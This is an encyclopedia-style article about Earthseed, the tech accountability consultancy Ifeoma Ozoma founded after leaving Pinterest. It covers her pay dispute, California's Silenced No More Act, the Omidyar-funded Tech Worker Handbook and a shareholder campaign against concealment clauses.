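# Earthseed, Ifeoma Ozoma's Tech Accountability Firm: Founding, Name, Mission, Funding and Structure

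## How and why Ifeoma Ozoma founded Earthseed in 2020

Earthseed is a small American consulting firm that Ifeoma Ozoma founded in 2020, after she left a public policy job at the social media company Pinterest. It works on tech accountability, the effort to make technology companies answer for harm to their workers, their users or the public. Through the firm, Ozoma backed the Silenced No More Act, a California law on workplace secrecy. She also put together the Tech Worker Handbook, a free website for workers thinking of speaking out, and helped start a shareholder campaign called the Transparency in Employment Agreements Coalition. The firm is named after an invented religion in Octavia Butler's novel *Parable of the Sower*.

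### The dispute at Pinterest

Ozoma studied political science at Yale and then worked in public policy and government relations at Google and Facebook. Pinterest hired her in July 2018 as a public policy and social impact manager. She worked on removing vaccine misinformation from the site and got the company to stop promoting former slave plantations as wedding venues, a change that brought it good press in December 2019.

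Her first complaint was about pay. Tech companies sort their staff into levels, and the level sets the range of salary and stock a person can get. In August 2020 Ozoma gave her account to The Root's *'There Is Literally No Way to Catch Up'*. Pinterest had told her that her salary was the highest available in her bracket. Two months or so into the job she saw the chart of levels and concluded that the company had placed her three levels too low for her experience. Raises do not easily repair that, because colleagues who start higher get raises too. The law firm Constantine Cannon makes this point in Constantine Cannon's *2021 Whistleblower of the Year Candidate*, which credits her with two raises and a promotion at Pinterest and still treats her as underpaid. (Two of the firm's lawyers helped with her handbook, so it is a friendly source.)

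Ozoma said in WQCS's *Pinterest Sounds A More Contrite Tone After Black Former Employees Speak Out* (2020) that she spent five months in fruitless discussions with her manager, his manager and human resources before she hired a lawyer. In June 2019 a white male engineer at Pinterest gave her personal details to an online group known for publishing such information. Her phone number, photograph and email address spread across YouTube, Reddit and 4chan, and threats of assault and murder followed. Ozoma said that Pinterest fired the engineer a week later, but The Root reported that the company did not punish him. She then received a performance review from a manager she had already complained about. She said the manager marked her down for not presenting the arguments in favour of plantation weddings, and the review affected her pay.

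Ozoma left Pinterest in late May 2020, according to Reuters' *Two former Pinterest policy employees say they faced racism at work* (2020). TPInsights' *The Next Frontier of the Tech Worker Movement* dates her exit to three days before a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, or 22 May. Companies across the country, including Pinterest, then declared their support for Black Lives Matter. On 15 June, Ozoma responded in a Twitter thread, calling Pinterest's solidarity "a joke" and alleging unfair pay, racial discrimination and retaliation. Aerica Shimizu Banks, a Black colleague who had worked on the same three-person team and left at the same time, posted her own allegations that day.

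Some later accounts overstate the time between Ozoma's departure and her thread, which was a little over three weeks. Michigan Public's *'It Really Is A Gag Order'* (2021) reports that she kept quiet for more than a year, and a California Senate analysis that cites the report puts the gap at about a year. The error may come from her pay dispute with Pinterest, which had lasted roughly a year. Accounts of how she left also differ slightly. In the 2020 thread she wrote that she had "decided to leave", Shimizu Banks said the company had pushed them both to quit, and in a 2022 interview Ozoma listed herself among workers whose employers had fired them.

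Pinterest at first rejected the allegations, saying it had investigated thoroughly and was "confident both employees were treated fairly". About a week later, as WQCS reported, the chief executive, Ben Silbermann, wrote to staff that "parts of our culture are broken" and apologised for letting them down. A spokesman said the company never wanted anyone to feel as the two women had. The apology was about culture and conceded nothing specific about Ozoma's level or her review. One former insider told Business Insider that both women were well paid and that theirs was a story of "mismanaged expectations". Both women filed complaints with California's civil rights agency and obtained the right to sue, but The Root reported that they found the legal routes inadequate and had no plans to go further. No court tested these accounts.

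### The gap in California's 2018 laws

Ozoma took a legal risk by speaking out, because she had signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) when she left Pinterest. An NDA is a contract term that forbids a person to reveal specified information. It often comes with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a person to criticise the other party. A true statement can breach these terms, even though truth defeats a claim for defamation. A whistleblower, meaning a worker who discloses an employer's wrongdoing inside or outside the company, can therefore be sued for breaking an NDA. "If Pinterest decided to sue me, I would be bankrupted," Ozoma told Michigan Public, though the company did not sue. She consulted a lawyer before speaking out, and later told AFP that she had planned the disclosure "like a program or product launch".

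California had already restricted such agreements in two laws passed in 2018, after the #MeToo movement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021) describes both. SB 820 voided settlement terms that stopped people from disclosing the facts of sexual harassment or sex discrimination, but only if someone had already filed the claim in court or with a government agency. SB 1300 stopped employers from demanding silence about unlawful acts in exchange for a job, continued employment or a raise. It did not cover severance agreements, because a departing employee is not being offered continued employment.

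The filing rule and the severance gap got little attention in the press. Ozoma talked about the law's failure to cover race. SB 820 covered only discrimination based on sex, and she alleged both racial and sex discrimination. "Only one part of my identity was protected," she wrote in a New York Times op-ed that Constantine Cannon quotes. A Black woman who says her employer underpaid her because she is a Black woman cannot easily describe the sex discrimination without also describing the racial discrimination.

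The Senate committee used her case as an example. Its staff wrote that if her claims had rested on sex alone, SB 820 would have covered her and she probably would not have risked bankruptcy. The staff may have overstated the old law's protection. If Ozoma signed her NDA when she left and filed her state complaint only afterwards, as The Root reports, SB 820's filing rule could have left her unprotected even on a claim about sex. In that case, the gap in the law on severance agreements mattered to her as much as the omission of race. The bill Ozoma later supported addressed both problems by extending the settlement rule to every protected category and applying SB 1300's limits to severance agreements.

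She also objected to the wording of the contracts, which a change in the law would not fully fix. In KQED's *New California Bill Takes Aim at Non-Disclosure Agreements*, she argued that even agreements written to comply with the 2018 laws used language that confused and intimidated people. Workers who could not afford a lawyer might believe they had to stay silent when the law already allowed them to talk. This lack of information partly explains why she spent her first year on a guide for workers as well as a bill.

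### When the firm began, and what it did

None of the accounts gives a founding month, but the second half of 2020 is the safest estimate. In *How to Build a Slingshot to Take on Big Tech Goliaths* (Hendrix, 2021), an interview from November 2021, Ozoma said she founded the firm "after leaving Pinterest", so it cannot predate late May 2020. She also called it the umbrella for all her work "over the last year" and said she had been working on the handbook for more than a year, which points to the autumn of 2020 or a little earlier. The Root's August article weakly supports this timing. It reported that neither Ozoma nor Shimizu Banks had worked full-time since filing her complaint, and it mentioned a consulting company run by Shimizu Banks but none run by Ozoma, though the reporter may have left it out. The firm had a public name by March 2021, and by April Senate papers listed it as a sponsor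 of the new bill.

Ozoma may have founded a firm partly because another job looked unlikely. That summer, TPInsights reported that she was preparing for a long job search, and she later asked Hendrix how many people who speak out can find work in their field again. She also told him that she had known from the beginning that she wanted "to both speak up and push for actual change". She did not explain more fully in these interviews why she chose a consultancy over a charity or a campaign group.

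The early firm was broader than its later reputation. For a talk in March 2021, the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *TEC Talks* described Earthseed as supporting individuals, organisations and companies on tech accountability, public policy, health misinformation and related communications. Mozilla Festival's *Ifeoma Ozoma* (2021) used almost the same words in the same month. The Notre Dame biography also lists six of her projects. Two concern workers who speak out: the California bill, and a research project, with money from the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, to provide resources for tech whistleblowers. Three concern misinformation:

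- advice to a United Nations agency on coronavirus vaccine messaging and vaccine misinformation
- advice to large nonprofits on misinformation and on how to deal with the big platforms
- a juror's seat for a Google News Initiative fund against vaccine misinformation

The sixth was a place on a prize committee at the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public. The list doesn't name any company as a client or identify the UN agency or the nonprofits. It describes Ozoma's work and not expressly the firm's, though her umbrella remark suggests she made little distinction between the two.

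This work followed from her old job at Pinterest, where she had been known for her work on vaccine misinformation. That expertise was in demand in early 2021 because the Covid-19 vaccines were new. The work also did not depend on her having broken an NDA.

A year later the standard description had hardly changed. The contributors' page of The Tech Worker Handbook still named health misinformation among the firm's subjects, as did the introduction to Ozoma's mid-2022 interview with Sun in *Urgency and Agency in Technology Policy*. But in the interview, Ozoma described her misinformation work as part of her time at Pinterest and said that what she had done since leaving was "focused on workers' rights, policy, and climate change". By then, Hinchliffe (2022), in the Fortune article *Microsoft is the latest company to drop NDAs*, described her as a tech accountability consultant and wrote entirely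 about NDAs. Ozoma's statements and work therefore shifted well before her official biography did. She also named climate change as a focus, but none of the projects these accounts describe is about climate.

### Two aims

The best source for Earthseed's purpose is *Welcome to the Tech Worker Handbook*, a signed text from October 2021 that Ozoma wrote as the firm's founder, because the firm's own descriptions list only subjects and kinds of client. She says that since going public she had focused on positive change for tech workers "through practical means", and she names two such means, reforming labour laws and creating accessible resources.

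The resources were for people deciding whether to disclose something. "Individuals should not have to rely on whisper networks for justice," she writes, meaning that basic knowledge about lawyers, reporters and personal security should not depend on whom a worker knows. She is careful not to recruit whistleblowers. She defines whistleblowing as speaking up "in order to improve a situation for others", considers it an individual decision, and offers help to those who make it. She sees "no chance of accountability without transparency", so the other aim was to change the rules that keep workers quiet.

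Later accounts make Earthseed look more narrowly focused than it was. Kapor Center's *Ifeoma Ozoma*, a staff biography from the organisation she later joined, describes Earthseed as the place where she co-sponsored the Silenced No More Act. A December 2022 CNN profile, republished by ABC17 News, describes how she encountered the gap in the law and then began educating whistleblowers, companies and legislators. Both accounts are fair and agree with what she wrote in 2021, but they leave out that she had also been advising a UN agency about vaccines.

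### The name and Ozoma's theory of change

Butler published *Parable of the Sower* in 1993 and set it in 2024. The main character, Lauren Olamina, is 15 when the story opens. Sierra Club's *Harvest of Survivors* describes her living in a walled cul-de-sac near Los Angeles, in a country worn down by climate change and poverty, among adults waiting for the good old days to come back. Olamina thinks they will wait forever. She develops her own religion, the fictional Earthseed, and writes it down in short verses.

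The central claim of the fictional Earthseed religion is that "God is Change". It teaches that change is the one lasting truth and the one power nobody escapes. Change has no plan for anybody, but people can influence its direction, and those who do not try become its victims. Believers therefore have a duty to shape change. The religion also has a long-range goal, the Destiny, which is for humanity "to take root among the stars" (quoted in Material Intelligence's *Acorns in Earthseed*). Olamina founds a settlement, Acorn, to start her followers toward this goal. Butler's novels have many admirers, and several groups unconnected to Ozoma also call themselves Earthseed.

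Ozoma has talked about her debt to Butler at least twice. In 2022 she told Sun that her theory of change came from her view of Butler's *Parable* books, which for her meant preferring practical work that brings tangible results soon. "Theorizing and intellectualizing does not change the material positions of workers," she said. She had no patience with convenings or "thought papers". When foundations wanted a study before they would back her shareholder work, she thought they were wasting her time and that it was better to try something that month and find out it failed.

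Some people in her field would object that this approach relies too much on lone insiders and meetings with powerful investors, and too little on collective organising. Ozoma knew this objection but did not accept that she had to choose between them. She told Sun that workers need something to organise around, and that they get it when one of them speaks up first. She saw refusing to meet big asset managers as a kind of purity that does nothing to improve anyone's contract. Her answer is strongest for problems like NDAs, where both the clause and the law that can void it are known. It applies less to harms that nobody yet knows how to describe, where some of the theorising she dislikes might be useful.

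The second account, in *Breaking the Code of Silence* (Ozoma and De Angelis, 2026), is more personal. At the end of a long conversation, De Angelis, the interviewer, says that Ozoma founded the firm in 2020 and took its name from Butler's novel. Ozoma replies that the core tenet of the fictional Earthseed is that God is change, and that "we have our own role to play in changing things". She says she cannot change everything, but she can change "small things that I have the ability to touch". She cannot change Hollywood, or choose the president without billions of dollars, but she does know how laws are made.

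Ozoma's answer is a modest reading of a very ambitious creed. Olamina wants to found a religion and send its followers to other planets, but Ozoma mentions neither the Destiny nor a community of believers. She also leaves out the second half of Butler's best-known verse, in which whatever a person changes also changes them. She keeps the duty to act, but limits it to what one person can do with their training and contacts.

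## Omidyar Network's support and the Tech Worker Handbook, 2021 to 2023

Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, paid for the Tech Worker Handbook. The organisation makes grants and invests in companies. It began funding what it calls responsible tech workers in 2018, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Tech Whistleblowing*, and by 2020 it had publicly argued for doing so.

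### Why a technology fortune backed tech workers

*Why we're investing in the rise of the responsible tech worker* (Drinkwater, 2020) argued that market incentives had led technology companies to do real harm, and that much of the change would have to come from people working inside them. The article, by Sarah Drinkwater, a director at Omidyar Network, appeared on 17 June 2020, two days after Ozoma's Twitter thread about Pinterest, but does not mention her. Drinkwater listed five things responsible tech workers need: education, practical tools, ways to push back, new role models and places to meet. As an example of a way to push back, she cited Coworker, a nonprofit that helps tech workers organise. She also announced a grant to a professional association for staff who write and enforce content rules. Facebook, Google and Twitter also supported the association. She did not discuss whistleblowers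 or workers who had already lost their jobs.

In a separate effort a month earlier, Omidyar Network had pledged $35 million to strengthen the bargaining power of struggling workers, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Omidyar Network Commits $35 Million to Give Struggling Workers More Power*. Omidyar Network's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, blamed low-paid workers' weak position on the design of the economy, including the rollback of labour law.

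By early 2021 the language about tech was blunter. Omidyar Network's slides for two public events, *Tech Whistleblowing* (2021) and *The Tech Worker Labor Movement* (2021), both include the line that change "will not come from executives but from workers stepping into their power". Ozoma held a similar view, telling Hendrix that a strike by site reliability engineers, who keep a platform running, would get company leaders' attention in a way that hearings and lawsuits had not. But she directed much of her own effort at legislators and shareholders, so she evidently did not expect workers to bring about all the change from the inside.

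### The plan of 9 February 2021

Drinkwater and Aniyia Williams, a principal at Omidyar Network, hosted the first of those events, where Ozoma presented her plan. State Senator Connie Leyva had introduced the Silenced No More Act the day before, and Ozoma's slides covered both the bill and the help for whistleblowers.

Omidyar Network's presentation defines a tech whistleblower as any worker in the industry, technical or not, who reports wrongdoing, whether abuse of employees or harm to people outside the company. Ozoma associated tech whistleblowing mainly with civil penalties, such as a lawsuit over an NDA, rather than the criminal charges that leakers of government secrets can face. She limited the project to the United States for the time being, though anyone would be able to read the results.

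The first of the plan's two tracks was a set of free guides covering the law, the media, security and first-hand stories. At that stage, the guides on the first three subjects were mostly lists of questions, such as when a worker should bring in a lawyer, what a contingency agreement is, whether a reporter can guarantee anonymity, and how workers can document a problem when their only device belongs to the company. For the stories, Ozoma planned to start with an existing series from Whistleblowing International Network, a federation of whistleblower support groups.

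She wanted unions, campaign groups and informal online communities of tech workers to share the guides openly. If the guides reached everybody, people thinking of speaking out could get them safely.

Under the second track, Omidyar Network would fund direct grants to people whose employers had fired them or pushed them out for whistleblowing and who needed help with physical or mental health care. The grants could cover therapy, premiums for insurance bought on a public exchange, or payments under COBRA, the federal law that lets people keep an employer's health plan for a time after leaving, usually at their own expense. Omidyar Network would also pay for support groups. This track was "still being scoped out at Omidyar Network", according to the slides.

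Ozoma told Hendrix that she had lost her job and health insurance, and her first advice to anyone considering a disclosure was to work out whether they could afford to lose theirs.

### What happened to the relief money

There is no public sign that Omidyar Network funded the second track. The launch announcements for the handbook do not mention it, and neither Omidyar Network's 2022 tax return nor its list of current investments up to March 2024 includes a relief fund for whistleblowers. The list includes $850,000, approved in June 2023, for The Tech We Want Infrastructure Fund, but Omidyar Network gives no purpose for it there, and nothing connects it to whistleblowers. A small or private grant remains possible. But a relief fund has to advertise to reach the people it is meant to help, so the lack of any public mention is fairly good evidence that this one never opened.

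The nearest equivalent, the Coworker Solidarity Fund, was already running when Ozoma gave her talk. According to the fund's *Worker Funds*, a group of tech workers approached Coworker in 2019 after seeing and suffering retaliation, and the fund opened in December 2020. It gave $2,500 each to 50 people in its first round. The money ran out in less than two weeks, according to Shareable's *The Solidarity Fund is helping labor organizers take on Big Tech*. Omidyar Network included the fund in the timeline of its own work that it showed at both events, and Eshanthi Ranasinghe, an Omidyar Network principal, is listed as treasurer on the fund's board.

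The two ideas differ in whom they help. The Coworker Solidarity Fund offers stipends to workers who face retaliation for workplace organising. Someone who acts alone and takes documents to a reporter may not fit that description, and a $2,500 stipend would cover little of the cost of months of insurance and therapy.

### The handbook

The guides appeared on 6 October 2021 as a free website. The timing was lucky, because whistleblowers were in the news after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had given the Wall Street Journal the material for a major series on the company. Ozoma told Hendrix that reporters had been asking her for the handbook for a year because they wanted something to give sources they could not properly advise themselves. She guessed that she had also received thousands of messages since going public, some of them from doctors, lawyers and government workers. She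 said that "none of the information is new" but that nobody had put it in one place.

Earthseed appears as the handbook's creator in The Tech Worker Handbook's *Contributors*, but outside specialists wrote the guides.

| Guide | Who wrote it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers who have gone to the press | Legal questions before, during and after speaking out |
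| Media | Lioness, a company that helps workers tell their stories publicly | Dealing with reporters and keeping control of one's story |
| Security | Matt Mitchell, a security researcher, and Elite Strategy Global, a risk consultancy | Protecting devices, identity and physical safety |
| Stories | Whistleblowing International Network | Whistleblowers' experiences in their own words |

Ozoma chose the subjects, found the partners and told them what she needed. For example, she wanted Lioness to explain the choices a source has, because people who have no experience with reporters tend to assume they must answer every question on the record.

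The research for the legal guide is the most visible. Delphine Halgand-Mishra, executive director of The Signals Network, says in its *Launch of The Tech Worker Handbook* that her staff spent months interviewing whistleblowers and lawyers. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Acknowledgments* credits five whistleblowers, including Ozoma, along with seven lawyers and two labour organisers. The whistleblowers include Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, and the lawyers include Ben Wizner, who has advised Edward Snowden. Ozoma named every whistleblower who had given the site a story or a quotation, as suggested by Chelsey Glasson, who contributed to the media guide.

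The site is for everyone who works for a tech company, including cooks and warehouse staff. In her welcome text, *Preparedness is Power*, Ozoma contrasts it with the handbooks employers give new staff, which contain what the employer wants them to know. She presents the site as neither a whistleblowing manual nor an appeal to blow the whistle. The Signals Network says its guide does not offer legal advice.

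Not all the contributors kept to that neutral position. The site's introduction to the stories guide expresses the hope that reading the stories "encourages others to break the silence", which comes close to a call to action. Several contributors also earn a living from the kind of help they describe, or exist to provide it, and the site invites readers to use the contributors' page as a contact list. This is convenient for a worker who needs a lawyer or a publicist quickly, but it also means that some of the people explaining the options have an interest in which one the worker takes. The handbook's best protection against this is its blunt treatment of risk, which starts with whether a person can afford to speak out at all.

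Ozoma published everything under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA 4.0. Anyone may copy, adapt and republish the guides if they credit the source and release their own version on the same terms. A union could put the security guide on its own site without asking permission. The licence suited the February plan to spread the guides through many groups at once.

The day after the launch, Ozoma and Halgand-Mishra spoke at NetGain Partnership's webinar *Tech Whistleblowing* (2021). By late November, Ozoma had counted more than 53,000 visitors to the site, roughly a thousand a day. That is a large audience for a guide to employment risks, although the figure is her own and Haugen's disclosures probably drew some of the visitors. The count does not show how many visitors were tech workers or whether the guide helped anyone make a better decision.

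### The Luminaries

The February 2021 talk was part of a series of online conversations called The Tech We Want. On 7 September 2022, Omidyar Network announced a much larger programme under the same name, a four-year, $8 million portfolio to support alternatives to the dominant tech culture. Ozoma was one of its first 15 "Luminaries", for 2022 and 2023. The others included Ellen Pao, who ran the diversity nonprofit Project Include, the scholar Safiya Noble, and Lilibeth Gangas of the Kapor Center, which Ozoma later joined. Their task was to "co-create a collective vision" for ethical technology. Ozoma had told Sun she had no patience for much the same kind of work.

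The $8 million was the budget for the entire programme, not a grant to Earthseed. Omidyar Network did not say in the announcement whether it paid the Luminaries. Its investment list shows $200,000 for Start.coop in September 2022 and $300,000 for Zebras Unite in October, each led by a Luminary. Earthseed is not on the list.

Some of the group already had ties to the funder. Williams, who led the programme, had co-founded Zebras Unite and the Black Innovation Alliance, whose chief executive was another Luminary. Ozoma's selection therefore shows that Omidyar Network still valued her a year after the handbook, but it is not evidence of a second grant.

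Omidyar Network's *The Tech We Want* describes Earthseed as advising organisations on tech accountability and public policy. This description omits health misinformation, which the standard biography still included in mid-2022.

### How much money, and for what

The Tech Worker Handbook lists Omidyar Network as "Funder". The Signals Network and Axios' *Tech whistleblower launches site for tech whistleblowers* both reported the funding at the launch, and Ozoma's Notre Dame biography had mentioned it seven months earlier. Business Insider's *The woman who went public about Pinterest's workplace problems created a handbook* (2021) attributes the money to Omidyar Network's "tech accountability fund". None of these sources gives an amount, and no figure has surfaced elsewhere.

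The available financial records do not show Omidyar Network's support for Earthseed or the handbook. In its 2022 tax return, Omidyar Network (2025) reports that its charitable foundation paid $30.4 million in grants, and it itemises gifts as small as $500. The list does not mention Earthseed, Ozoma, the handbook, The Signals Network or Lioness. The foundation also reports paying only two contractors more than $50,000 for professional services that year, both investment managers. But Ozoma did most of the work on the handbook in 2020 and 2021, so a payment for it would more likely appear in an earlier return. Omidyar Network's investment list may also omit earlier grants, because the organisation lists prior grants separately.

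The money may also have come from a different part of the organisation. Omidyar Network makes grants through its foundation but invests in for-profit businesses through a limited liability company, which does not have to file the same public return. Earthseed was a consulting firm, so it could have received money without appearing among the foundation's grants.

No published account describes a grant for Earthseed's general costs or Omidyar money for its work on the California bill. Some of the handbook money may have paid for Ozoma's time, which would be hard to distinguish from support for such a small firm, but nobody has published a breakdown. The search for money for the shareholder campaign was separate.

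In her February slides, Ozoma had called transparency essential to trust, "so funding and all contributions must be clearly stated". The handbook meets the basic requirement by naming its funder, every guide's author, the designer and the copyeditor. It does not disclose the amount of funding, the terms, whether the contributors were paid or whether Omidyar Network saw the text before publication. The Signals Network also describes Matt Mitchell as "of the Ford Foundation", but his entry on the handbook's contributors' page does not mention Ford. For a worker deciding whether to trust the site, the funder's name matters far more than the amount, but the terms matter too because they would show what the funder could ask for in return.

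### Independence from the funder

Omidyar Network's wealth came from a technology company, and its staff's slides openly described an organisation that "grew up in Silicon Valley" alongside the companies whose dominance it now challenged. It also continued to invest in the industry. According to its *Who We Are*, in 2024 it led a group of philanthropies that invested in the AI company Anthropic, whose employees are among the people the handbook addresses. A funder with these ties could have reasons to prefer a gentler guide.

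By Ozoma's own account, this did not happen. In her welcome text she thanks Drinkwater and Williams for giving her "the time and respect to carry it out honestly and independently". This is weak evidence, because people rarely criticise a funder while thanking them. Still, none of the published accounts reports any interference, and the guides do not read like the work of a cautious sponsor. The site's introduction to them warns that a former employer's lawyers may send private investigators to harass a worker's family. The Anthropic investment came three years after the launch, too late to shape the original text. By then the open licence also limited what any funder could do, because anyone who had copied the guides could keep them online.

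## How a small firm worked through partners, 2021 and 2022

Ozoma chose the handbook's subjects, and specialists wrote the guides. Earthseed also relied on partners in its two campaigns against workplace secrecy, in which lawyers, a lobbyist and investors did what the firm could not do itself.

Little is public about the firm's structure. Published accounts name only Ozoma at Earthseed, usually as founder and principal, but she may have had staff. None gives a headcount or the firm's legal form. Web searches bring up no entry for the firm in a state business register, though a direct search of the registers might. Ozoma lives in New Mexico, according to her biography in Ozoma and De Angelis, but she may have registered the firm elsewhere. A New Mexico entry might reveal little, because a limited liability company there does not have to name its members or managers, according to Topograph,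 a guide to business registers.

Earthseed offered its services to companies while Ozoma was pressing companies to change their contracts. No client list is public, so readers cannot check whether any of the same companies were involved. No published account alleges a conflict of interest.

### What Ozoma brought and what partners supplied

Ozoma told Sun that she wanted knowledgeable people involved from the start but would not wait until everything was perfect. For the California bill, she worked with co-sponsors who were lawyers. She also hired a lobbyist, whom she did not name, to explain the legislative process and make sure the campaign handled its disclosures properly. Coworker contributed its knowledge of organising. For the later shareholder campaign, investment firms and their clients could file proposals.

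Ozoma contributed the idea, her own case and her knowledge of how tech companies make policy. She said that after working at three of them, she could tell the people who made decisions from spokespeople and middle managers. In her view, most of the people she had dealt with would not risk their jobs to do the right thing, but they did not want to be blamed for doing the wrong thing. She therefore put her requests in writing, made the issue public and let executives know that she understood the risk they were taking.

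### The Silenced No More Act

State Senator Connie Leyva introduced the bill, SB 331, on 8 February 2021. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that back it and help shape it. Equal Rights Advocates' *ERA Co-Sponsors “Silenced No More” Act to end silencing of workers* (2021), published that day, names two, Equal Rights Advocates and the California Employment Lawyers Association. It quotes Ozoma as a former Pinterest employee who supports the bill and does not mention Earthseed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed Earthseed as a third sponsor in its analysis for the hearing on 13 April. Earthseed therefore seems to have become a formal sponsor during those nine weeks, although Ozoma publicly presented the bill the day after Leyva introduced it.

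The lawyers' groups had staff who worked on legislation, and Leyva had written SB 820, one of the two 2018 laws that the bill extended. Ozoma gave them a case that showed why the old law was inadequate. The February announcement describes two unnamed Black women who had accused a large tech company of race and gender discrimination. According to the announcement, they settled, and SB 820 protected only part of their account. By April, the committee's analysis named Ozoma.

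She may also have broadened the bill's support. Many of the 35 supporters on the committee's list are unions, legal aid groups and women's organisations, but the list also includes some unusual backers for a state employment bill: the AI Now Institute (a research group), The Real Facebook Oversight Board (a group of Facebook's critics) and the whistleblower federation that later provided stories for the handbook. Ozoma told Hendrix that she had asked several prominent tech accountability organisations for support and that most were not interested.

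Tech companies said little about the bill in public, and trade associations opposed it instead. Veena Dubal, a labour law professor, told Michigan Public that she did not expect the companies' public relations staff to publicly oppose such a bill, even if it might damage the reputation of companies where harassment was common.

The Senate passed the bill 29 to 8 in May and the Assembly passed it 58 to 13 in August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB331* (2021). Leyva's statement on the May vote, which appears in Disability Rights California's *SB 331 Empowers Workers and Helps to End Hostile Work Environments*, lists Earthseed as a joint sponsor with the two lawyers' groups. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 7 October, a day after the handbook came out.

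### What the law changed and left alone

As well as extending the 2018 laws to race and severance agreements, the act contains several practical protections, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 331* (2021):

- A contract that restricts what workers may say about conditions at work has to tell them that they can still discuss unlawful acts.
- An employer offering a severance agreement has to tell the worker about the right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days to do so.
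- The worker needs only reasonable cause to believe that the conduct was unlawful.

Legislators added the required notice after the April draft. It partly addresses Ozoma's complaint that even lawful contracts frightened people into silence, though no published source shows who proposed the notice.

Employers can still protect trade secrets, keep the size of a payment confidential and ask departing workers to give up their right to sue. They can also forbid criticism of lawful conduct. The committee's staff gave the example of a restaurant, which can stop employees from badmouthing its burgers but not from revealing that the meat is spoiled.

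The act also leaves a gap for disputes that end early. It kept SB 820's requirement of a formal claim, and its severance rule exempts negotiated settlements of complaints that workers made through their employer's internal process. A worker who complains to human resources, has the chance to consult a lawyer and settles before going to an agency can therefore still sign away the right to speak. Ozoma's dispute began with months of internal discussions, so a worker in a similar position today could still be unprotected.

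The wider settlement rule also covers only agreements signed from 1 January 2022, which excludes the one Ozoma signed in 2020. She told Sun that a settlement between Pinterest and shareholders from Rhode Island had released all the company's former employees from NDAs about harassment and discrimination. If so, the shareholders did more than the new law to free her from her contract. When Newsom signed the bill, Ozoma tweeted that 40 million people would no longer have to stay silent. That is roughly California's whole population, so the figure doesn't account for these exceptions.

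### The employers' objection

Thirteen business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the bill would "essentially eliminate the use of severance agreements". Employers do not have to offer severance pay. They offer it partly to avoid lawsuits, protect confidential information and preserve their reputations, so a law that removed these benefits would leave them little reason to pay. The groups also expected more litigation and said employers would wait for a formal claim before offering money.

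The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff replied that the bill left the first two benefits intact, and Leyva offered amendments to make this explicit. The staff accepted part of the point about reputation, because an employer could no longer buy silence about illegal conduct through an ordinary severance deal. But they doubted that this silence had been worth much, because few former employees could pay large damages and suing one for describing discrimination would be a public relations disaster.

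The staff had the better argument on the text of the law. Several large companies later chose to extend similar rules beyond California, which also counts against the Chamber's prediction. But these companies are an imperfect test, because a big tech company can afford severance pay more easily than a restaurant or a small contractor.

### How a state law became an argument about financial risk

Ozoma started thinking about how to protect more workers while the bill was still before the legislature, according to Hinchliffe. She turned to shareholder proposals, which are requests that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Her hypothesis was that such proposals usually failed because nobody had made a clear case to investors. She told Sun that shareholder activism in tech was "all carrot, no stick", and she thought new laws could provide the stick. The argument went as follows:

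1. Companies with staff in California had to change their contracts there, and other states were passing or considering similar laws. A company that kept its old contracts elsewhere would have to manage a patchwork of rules, with a legal risk if it got them wrong.
2. Secrecy hides misconduct from investors as well as from other workers. An investor cannot check a company's claims about fair treatment if its employees are not free to contradict them.
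3. When the misconduct comes out, the company pays for settlements, and the cost falls on its shareholders.
4. Managers may want to hide problems for which they are responsible, so shareholders should not simply trust them to deal with the risk.
5. Investors should therefore ask the board for a public report on the risks of concealment clauses, the campaign's term for contract language that keeps workers silent about unlawful treatment.

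Pinterest was Ozoma's main example for the third step. She gave Sun two figures for its settlements, $75 million and "almost $100 million". The lower figure is closer to the $72.5 million total for the two best-known cases. Pinterest settled with a former chief operating officer for $22.5 million and committed $50 million to diversity work to end a shareholder lawsuit.

Sums like that would be negligible for a company as large as Apple, so two of the investors involved, Meredith Benton of Whistle Stop Capital and Kristin Hull of Nia Impact Capital, relied more on other arguments. In Proxy Preview's *Concealing Harassment and Discrimination Claims Hinders Diversity Efforts* (2022), they argued that concealment could damage a company's brand and make it harder to recruit people, and that it conflicted with the diversity pledges companies had made in 2020.

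### The TEA Coalition

Earthseed helped form the Transparency in Employment Agreements (TEA) Coalition for the 2021–2022 season of annual meetings. Its partners included Whistle Stop Capital, a consultancy that helps investors press companies for social and environmental changes, and Open MIC, a nonprofit that organises shareholder campaigns in media and technology. *Pulling back the curtain on concealment clauses*, by Open MIC's advocacy director, Floberg, describes how they worked. The coalition compared companies' practices and chose targets by size, number of affected employees, workplace culture and public profile. It then prepared a separate case for each company. Shareholders working with the coalition approached the companies and, in many cases, filed proposals.

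Some companies agreed quickly. By November 2021, Ozoma told Hendrix, the software companies Expensify and Twilio had extended the California protections to more of their workers. Apple refused, and investors filed a proposal there. Apple then asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, for permission to leave the proposal off the ballot, saying the company did not use clauses of this kind. Nia Impact Capital replied that it had confidential information showing otherwise. Cher Scarlett, a former Apple software engineer, later said she had provided that information. The SEC rejected Apple's argument in December 2021, and the coalition won a similar dispute with Amazon.

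Six proposals reached a vote, and three won majorities. Floberg, who took part in the campaign, gives the percentages, but readers can easily check them against the vote totals that companies have to publish.

| Company | Proposal | Policy change in the campaign's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Passed with 69% | None mentioned |
| IBM | Passed with 65% | None mentioned |
| Apple | Passed with 50% | Disavowed concealment clauses in severance agreements |
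| Meta | Failed, with 62% of independent votes | None mentioned |
| Salesforce | Withdrawn | Extended California's protections to all US employees |
| Alphabet | Filed; result not given | Said that all Google employees worldwide had protection |
| Microsoft | No vote mentioned | Dropped non-disclosure clauses from separation agreements |

Apple's result was a bare majority, which rounds down to 50%. At Meta, most independent shareholders supported the proposal, but insiders had enough voting power to defeat it. Floberg does not name the other two companies that held votes. They were probably Amazon, whose attempt to exclude the proposal had failed, and Alphabet, which published a statement opposing it.

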